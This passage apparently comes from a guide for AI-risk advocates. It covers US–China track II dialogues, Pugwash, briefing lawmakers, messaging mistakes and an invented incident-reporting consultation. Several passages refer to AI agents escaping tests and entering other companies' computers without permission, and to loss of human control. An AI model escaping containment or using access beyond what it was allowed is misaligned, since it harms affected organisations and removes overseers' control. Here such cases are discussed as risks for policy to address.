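Trump told reporters on 20 November that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing, he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Bessent said that day that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect their understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Leaders can evidently take in a warning and look for an advantage at the same time, which doesn't fit either column of the table.

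In Washington and Beijing, one more person saying that superintelligence could be decisive will hardly make the race worse. The hazard now comes from more specific information. For example, an official who hears that a Chinese company has found a much cheaper way to train AI may immediately ask for an emergency programme. Technical details that would help an agency build a more capable system are also hazardous. Anyone who has to pass on evidence about a rival's progress should state how uncertain it is and what would show it to be wrong.

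The original hazard also remains in countries whose security services have not thought much about advanced AI. An adviser there is better off starting with the reliability of systems the service already uses.

### Unofficial dialogues

Experts from rival countries can also meet without their governments, speaking only for themselves. Diplomats call this track II diplomacy, and it is useful while official contacts are weak. In mid-November the US–China channel for AI incidents was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

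Guest and colleagues wrote their guide for meetings on catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, mostly between technical experts from American and Chinese institutions. They see two main benefits in such meetings. Participants return to their laboratories and universities with a better understanding of the risks, and they can work out the details of a measure, such as licences for large training runs, before governments have to negotiate it.

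The guide draws its advice from three past dialogue series or events, handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, and its writers, who admit they had little experience of such dialogues. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts. Most of the recommendations are sensible, but nobody has tested them on AI.

#### Whom to invite and where to meet

Good participants follow the rules of the meeting, are willing to look beyond their government's official position, and are listened to by people who make decisions. They should also know how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise, if a participant's company ignores what he said at the meeting, he will seem dishonest to them. Chinese participants will usually have closer links to their government than Americans do, which affects what they can say and how others interpret it.

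Guest and colleagues suggest including people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. But most countries with strong AI research are American allies. Apart from the United States and China, they found that India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most research that was not a clear American ally. They also suggested Singapore and Switzerland as neutral venues. India and Singapore have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which leaves organisers who want to look neutral to Beijing with fewer choices and makes Switzerland a better one.

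#### What to leave out

Participants should avoid discussing military uses of AI, because people tend to think about national security in terms of winning and losing. This seems to contradict Baum's advice to begin with nuclear weapons, but he was talking to officials who already work on them. Researchers who came to discuss accidents could easily drift into discussing military topics such as submarines.

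They should also avoid discussing the wider dispute between the two countries, or sharing technical details that would help someone build a more capable model. Guest and colleagues don't consider such leaks a large danger, since a researcher who wants to share an idea can publish it. But a company that fears leaks may forbid its staff to attend.

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so two experts can agree to work on it while one means preventing accidents and the other means stopping spies. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and social stability. Experts from both countries could write a glossary together, which would also be an easy first project.

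#### What to make public

Participants speak more freely if nobody may reveal who said what. Deciding whether to publish their names is harder, because doing so can give the meeting authority but can also expose people to attacks at home for talking to an adversary. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those who benefit from being named and stating that the list is incomplete. They don't think organisers can or should hide the names from governments.

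Suspicion of such contacts has probably grown in the United States since this autumn's spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive and a Chinese national. Officials may also think that participants are trying to conduct foreign policy without permission. It helps to invite both hawks and doves and to take money from a foundation without strong political ties.

A public statement at the end of a meeting, known as a readout, can show that experts on both sides are worried. Developers in each country sometimes argue that precautions are pointless because the other country will never take them, and a joint statement makes that harder to claim. The experts can also use it to propose a next step. After scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the hazards of modified DNA, the main American funder of medical research adopted recommendations from their summary. But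 almost all of those scientists worked in the United States or friendly countries, so they had no rival government to convince.

### Pugwash and the dialogues on AI safety

Einstein signed another appeal shortly before his death in 1955, this time asking scientists to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear war. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 with 22 scientists from ten countries, according to New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024). Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, had left the American bomb project after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb.

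The conferences often get some of the credit for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, but it is hard to say how much they deserve. In 1962, scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed automatic stations that could detect underground tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few. The two governments then failed to agree on inspections and left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout gave them stronger reasons to sign it than any conference did.

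The case for Pugwash is better on missile defence. American scientists argued that defences would lead each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this in 1967, but Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument at Pugwash and related meetings and could explain it in Moscow. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The scientists probably made the idea of limits familiar, but Moscow also had a selfish reason to want them, because the United States had started building its own defences by then.

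Pugwash also lost some of its standing. Much of its early money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism, and President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Others thought the conferences were too anti-communist. An AI dialogue could lose standing in the same way if a donor had investments in China or a stake in an American developer.

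The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, later led the organisation that convenes them. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's highest prize. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed red lines for AI systems, such as a ban on copying themselves without human approval. In Venice that September they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for measures to keep advanced AI under human control.

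Chatham House cites the Beijing meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete, but warns that politicians can use supposedly independent experts for their own purposes. Prominent scientists from both countries have agreed on a text in the dialogues, which is useful for answering the claim that China doesn't care about the danger.

The dialogues' influence on governments is uncertain. Two years after the Venice meeting, the US and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and in November 2026 Xi told Trump that AI should remain "under human control", according to Rediff. But many other people had proposed both ideas, and the agents that escaped that summer gave the governments their own reason to act. To find out whether the dialogues matter, a funder could ask the Chinese and American officials setting up the incident channel where their draft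 came from.

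## Messages, trust and common mistakes in dealing with officials

An organisation that has chosen the right official can still lose that official's attention by making a vague request or sending the wrong person. Most advice on avoiding this comes from advocates describing their own work, without a comparison group. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez draws on her meetings for ControlAI. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, continues the account to February 2026, by which time she had given 126 introductory briefings to lawmakers and 14 to their staff.

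### A first approach

The organisation first needs to know who will make the decision and who already talks to that person. The decision-maker varies by country and measure. For British lawmakers, García Martínez recommends searching the parliamentary record for what each has said about AI. Ministries are harder to understand from outside. In the transcript by Leung and Baum, Baum warns that obscure details of bureaucratic procedure can be decisive, so it helps to ask a former official how a draft moves through the ministry.

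The next step is to call other groups that are trying to influence the same body. They may know that the ministry has already rejected the idea, or they may have their own meeting next week. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that AI safety groups weaken themselves by arriving with different demands. He admires the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to ask for a ban and won the Nobel Peace Prize. A common demand can get a subject onto the agenda without persuading the states that matter most. The campaign helped bring about a treaty in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

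The organisation then settles on one request. A lawmaker once interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up the next step earlier. A legislator can put a question to a minister, for example, while a civil servant can change a paragraph in a draft. The organisation should also decide beforehand what it would give up. If it wants companies to report AI incidents, it might accept a deadline of seven days instead of three, but not a definition that leaves out escaped agents.

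An organisation's founder may not be its best messenger. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, observed after the AI summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI and see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Segerie takes this as a reason to send people who are independent of American developers, though Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand.

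A messenger can also rely on other people's authority. When García Martínez raises the risk of extinction with a lawmaker, she hands him a 2023 statement instead of asserting the danger herself. The statement, signed by AI scientists and the heads of leading developers, called reducing that risk a global priority. If he suspects the executives of hyping their products, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. The names show that well-informed people are worried, but a lawmaker who later meets a distinguished sceptic will also need an argument.

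In meetings, plain language matters more than detail. About 80–85% of the lawmakers in García Martínez's first round of briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. They also needed to be able to repeat the argument to colleagues and constituents. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron gave a speech on superintelligence in the House of Lords and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). It also helps to ask about unspoken assumptions. One lawmaker thought a company's board would stop any dangerous system, and García Martínez suggests asking someone who believes this whether boards always work perfectly.

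Following up takes persistence. García Martínez wrote to lawmakers she had never met, reminded them relentlessly, and says nobody got angry, though some may have been annoyed and not replied. *Our current big stupid*, an essay about AI advocacy, says successful volunteers keep in touch with policymakers by sending them information and suggesting specific actions, such as a motion or a vote. It is also worth asking at the end of each meeting who else might be interested. ControlAI found its first ten supporters the hardest to get, but after it had 40 or 50, lawmakers began introducing their colleagues.

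On the day of a meeting, someone should write down who attended, what they asked and what each side promised. A successor will need this record, as will anyone who tries to measure the results. Notes taken during the meeting should be limited to a few key words, because García Martínez once made a lawmaker uneasy by taking notes too frantically. Emails to officials should be fit to publish, because governments sometimes release them, as Australia did after the Medicare intrusion.

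### Three styles of meeting

Segerie began with a style he calls the bazooka, delivering a prepared message whatever the official needed. He now more often acts as a useful assistant. He asks what the official is working on that month, then sends a short note about it or introduces someone who can help, even if the subject isn't the one he cares about most. In a typical note, he tells the official that she can propose a measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same wording. Weeks or months later, she may call with a question closer to his main concern. By then she trusts his advice and is more likely to listen to an unwelcome warning.

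An organisation can accept the risk of using the prepared message when it has many people to talk to. If each meeting has a 10% chance of putting the listener off for good, an organisation that briefs 300 legislators will put off about 30 and can still work with the other 270. With four officials, the chance of putting off at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If those four work closely together, the one who had the bad meeting can easily warn the other three.

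Assisting an official for two hours a week takes 52 hours over six months, enough for almost 70 of ControlAI's 45-minute briefings, not counting preparation. That is too much time to spend on a randomly chosen legislator, but it may be worthwhile for an official who writes the rules. The assistant may also spend those months on work that does nothing to reduce AI risk, and the official may leave before asking for advice.

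Advocates can prepare a message without rushing to deliver it. García Martínez describes an MP who offered to fetch coffee when a short meeting was already running late. To save time, she declined, but her colleague accepted. The colleague explained afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to want to make a sale and leave.

### Whether to name the main risk

In 2018 Baum warned officials about unintended harm but left out superintelligence. According to the transcript by Leung and Baum, he told the audience that policy people already had enough urgent work and that nobody was asking them to worry about superintelligence. He conceded that officials might not do much about the milder warning.

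Few organisations still name the worst outcomes, as the submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue show. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, "cyber" appeared in 518 of the 1,534 submissions, about a third, while only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". Segerie's team had searched for exact words, which misses other phrasings. A commenter had an AI model read the submissions and found 108 that raised loss of control. Segerie then checked the most likely candidates and found only around ten that discussed human extinction, permanent loss of power or uncontrollable superintelligence.

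More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", limits that nobody should cross in developing or using AI. Most of these submissions didn't mention extinction. But we can't tell from the count which organisations left it out deliberately, since many of them work on other problems or don't fear it.

Segerie has better evidence of deliberate silence from another case. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The final version named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The groups wanted the submission to help them gain access to officials, and feared that senior officials would stop reading if they disagreed with the first risk listed. Segerie's organisation, CeSIA, spent two weeks trying to get the risks named, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

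He argues that officials can't defend a recommendation if they don't know the reason for it. For example, if a ministry makes developers test whether their models can copy themselves, a company will eventually complain about the cost. An official who has never heard of loss of control will have no good answer and may drop the test.

Hesitation can also make a listener take the danger less seriously. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence, argues that people pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, and that they are more likely to treat the danger as obvious and serious if the speaker does.

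ControlAI's experience is some evidence that frankness can work. Staffers and MPs told the campaign that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", yet about a third of the lawmakers in the first round of briefings signed. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers supported the campaign, according to Fortune (2026). However, the statement attributes the concern about extinction to scientists and company leaders. The signatories themselves say only that superintelligent systems would compromise security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. Lawmakers can also benefit from taking a public position, which most civil servants can't do.

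The case for reticence is stronger in international institutions. Segerie concedes that CeSIA gets into some meetings partly because it doesn't look like a campaign group. He thinks that some organisations can campaign while others advise, and that speaking frankly has become less risky since the events around Mythos and Fable 5. An organisation that still fears losing access can host an event and invite independent researchers to explain the danger.

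Whether to raise loss of control in a first meeting should depend on whether the request makes sense without it. A ministry may want incident reports to protect hospitals from faulty software. An adviser can start there and explain loss of control at the next meeting, and Segerie accepts this kind of restraint in a first conversation. But a limit on training more capable models makes little sense to an official who has heard only about faulty software. Baum's reason for caution has also weakened now that heads of government talk about loss of control themselves. Advisers still need to take special care with security agencies, because a warning may encourage them to race.

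Whittlestone's warning against false pretences applies to anyone who starts with another benefit. She also suggests helping governments prepare for AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, which they need to do whatever they think of superintelligence. An adviser has left out too much if the official would feel misled after reading her organisation's website. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and Segerie now considers that a mistake.

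### Common mistakes and their early signs

**Damaging access for everyone.** One clumsy memo or public attack can make an official wary of every group that works on AI risk. The early sign is that she takes longer to answer people who did nothing wrong, or starts replying through a general mailbox. A single group would probably assume she was busy, so groups that share a contact should compare notes. Whoever caused the problem should tell the others and let someone else contact her next.

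**Flattering officials to keep access.** An adviser can gradually stop telling an official anything unwelcome, because each omission looks like tact. Rereading six months of memos will usually reveal the problem. If none of them contained anything the official would dislike, or a colleague keeps deleting the same paragraph, the adviser is giving up honesty for access. Setting a date for stating the main concern makes it harder to postpone.

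**Becoming one party's cause.** García Martínez expected British parties to react differently but found that a lawmaker's background, such as a degree in computer science or past work on environmental problems, mattered more than party. She gives every party the same message because lawmakers would soon notice any differences. An organisation should worry when only one party accepts its invitations, or when politicians use its material mainly to attack their opponents. It can look for a respected member of another party to host the next briefing, without changing the argument.

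Overclaiming can damage trust with officials. Segerie describes summit events at which officials heard the researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of doom at 99.999%. Some left shaken, but such a precise figure could convince others that the field is unserious. Campaigners can also exaggerate their support. ControlAI now argues for a ban on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, but its original statement asks for binding regulation, so presenting every signatory as a supporter of a ban would be misleading.

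Repeated requests for a source are an early sign that an official doubts what she is hearing. When officials asked Segerie whether Mythos was just hype, he agreed that Anthropic was good at marketing and that people had somewhat inflated the model's abilities, then explained why the trend was real. He also recommends publishing predictions before an event so that officials can check them later.

**Depending on industry money.** Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists in Washington in 2024, according to figures that García Martínez quotes. A small group can't match that, but it can offer independence. Several British lawmakers told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. A group that takes a developer's money weakens this advantage, even if the donor never asks for anything. Its independence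 is in serious doubt if the donor sees drafts before officials do, or if the group criticises every company except the donor. At a minimum, the group should name its funders before officials ask.

### When one organisation acts alone

Suppose that five organisations each learn in confidence that a minister is considering strict rules for frontier developers. Publicity would make him drop the idea, but each organisation has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that press coverage would commit him to the rules, and so telling the press. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% if only one organisation had known.

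The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can take a harmful step on their own, the more likely one of them will wrongly think it a good idea. If the five organisations voted and followed the majority, the step would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 6%. Voting protects them less if they all rely on the same sources, because they will then tend to be wrong together.

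Giving every organisation a veto creates the opposite problem. If a sentence about loss of control would improve a joint letter, and each of five organisations has an independent 20% chance of wrongly wanting it removed, the sentence stays in only 33% of the time. A coalition can therefore produce a letter that names no risk, even if most of its members would have named one. CeSIA's decision to send its own submission was a reasonable way to avoid this, since an additional frank submission could do little harm to the others.

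An organisation doesn't need anyone's permission for an ordinary briefing. It should get other groups to agree first when a mistake would hurt all of them and be hard to undo, as a leak would. It should be wary if it has stopped asking other groups because it expects them to object, or if it learns that several of them considered the same idea and rejected it.

### From a consultation to a briefing

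An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A government plans to make AI developers report serious incidents and allows six weeks for comments on its draft. The draft covers incidents that cause injury or financial loss. A three-person organisation notices that a developer would not have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers if it did no measurable damage.

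In the first week, a former civil servant tells the organisation who wrote the draft and that the national cybersecurity agency will receive the reports. The organisation then calls two other groups. One, which is asking for whistleblower protection, agrees to support the wider definition in its own submission. The other warns that a hundred identical emails about an earlier draft annoyed the official in charge, so the organisation drops its plan for an email campaign.

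Its two-page submission opens with replacement wording that would require developers to report any case in which an AI system enters computers without permission. The next paragraph gives the Medicare intrusion as an example. In another, the organisation explains that agents that get around their limits may be an early warning of AI that people can't control, which it says is its main concern. The submission ends with a list of the organisation's funders.

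After the deadline, the organisation asks the official for 45 minutes. It sends an engineer who used to handle security breaches at a bank, and a colleague to take notes. The engineer starts by asking what the ministry finds difficult about the draft. The official says companies have warned her about a flood of reports. The engineer has already estimated that the wider definition would produce 240 reports a year if ten developers each have two escapes a month. If only one escape in ten reaches a computer outside the developer's own company, a definition limited to those escapes would reduce the number to 24. The engineer says both rates are guesses and offers to ask security staff at two developers for better ones.

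The official then asks whether losing control of AI is just science fiction. The engineer answers that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but that agents have already escaped from tests.

The next morning, the organisation sends a one-page note with the narrower wording. It accepts a longer reporting deadline but insists that the wording cover escapes that do no damage, since the change would be pointless without them. A week later it passes on what the developers' security staff said. After a month without a reply, it sends one polite reminder. It doesn't pursue her as ControlAI pursues legislators, because the ministry has nobody else working on the subject.

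The final text covers agents that reach another organisation's computers, whether or not they cause damage. The cybersecurity agency had asked for something similar, so the organisation tells its funders only that one phrase in the text matches its note. It also sends the official a paragraph on why harmless escapes matter, which she can use when companies ask her to remove them from the text.
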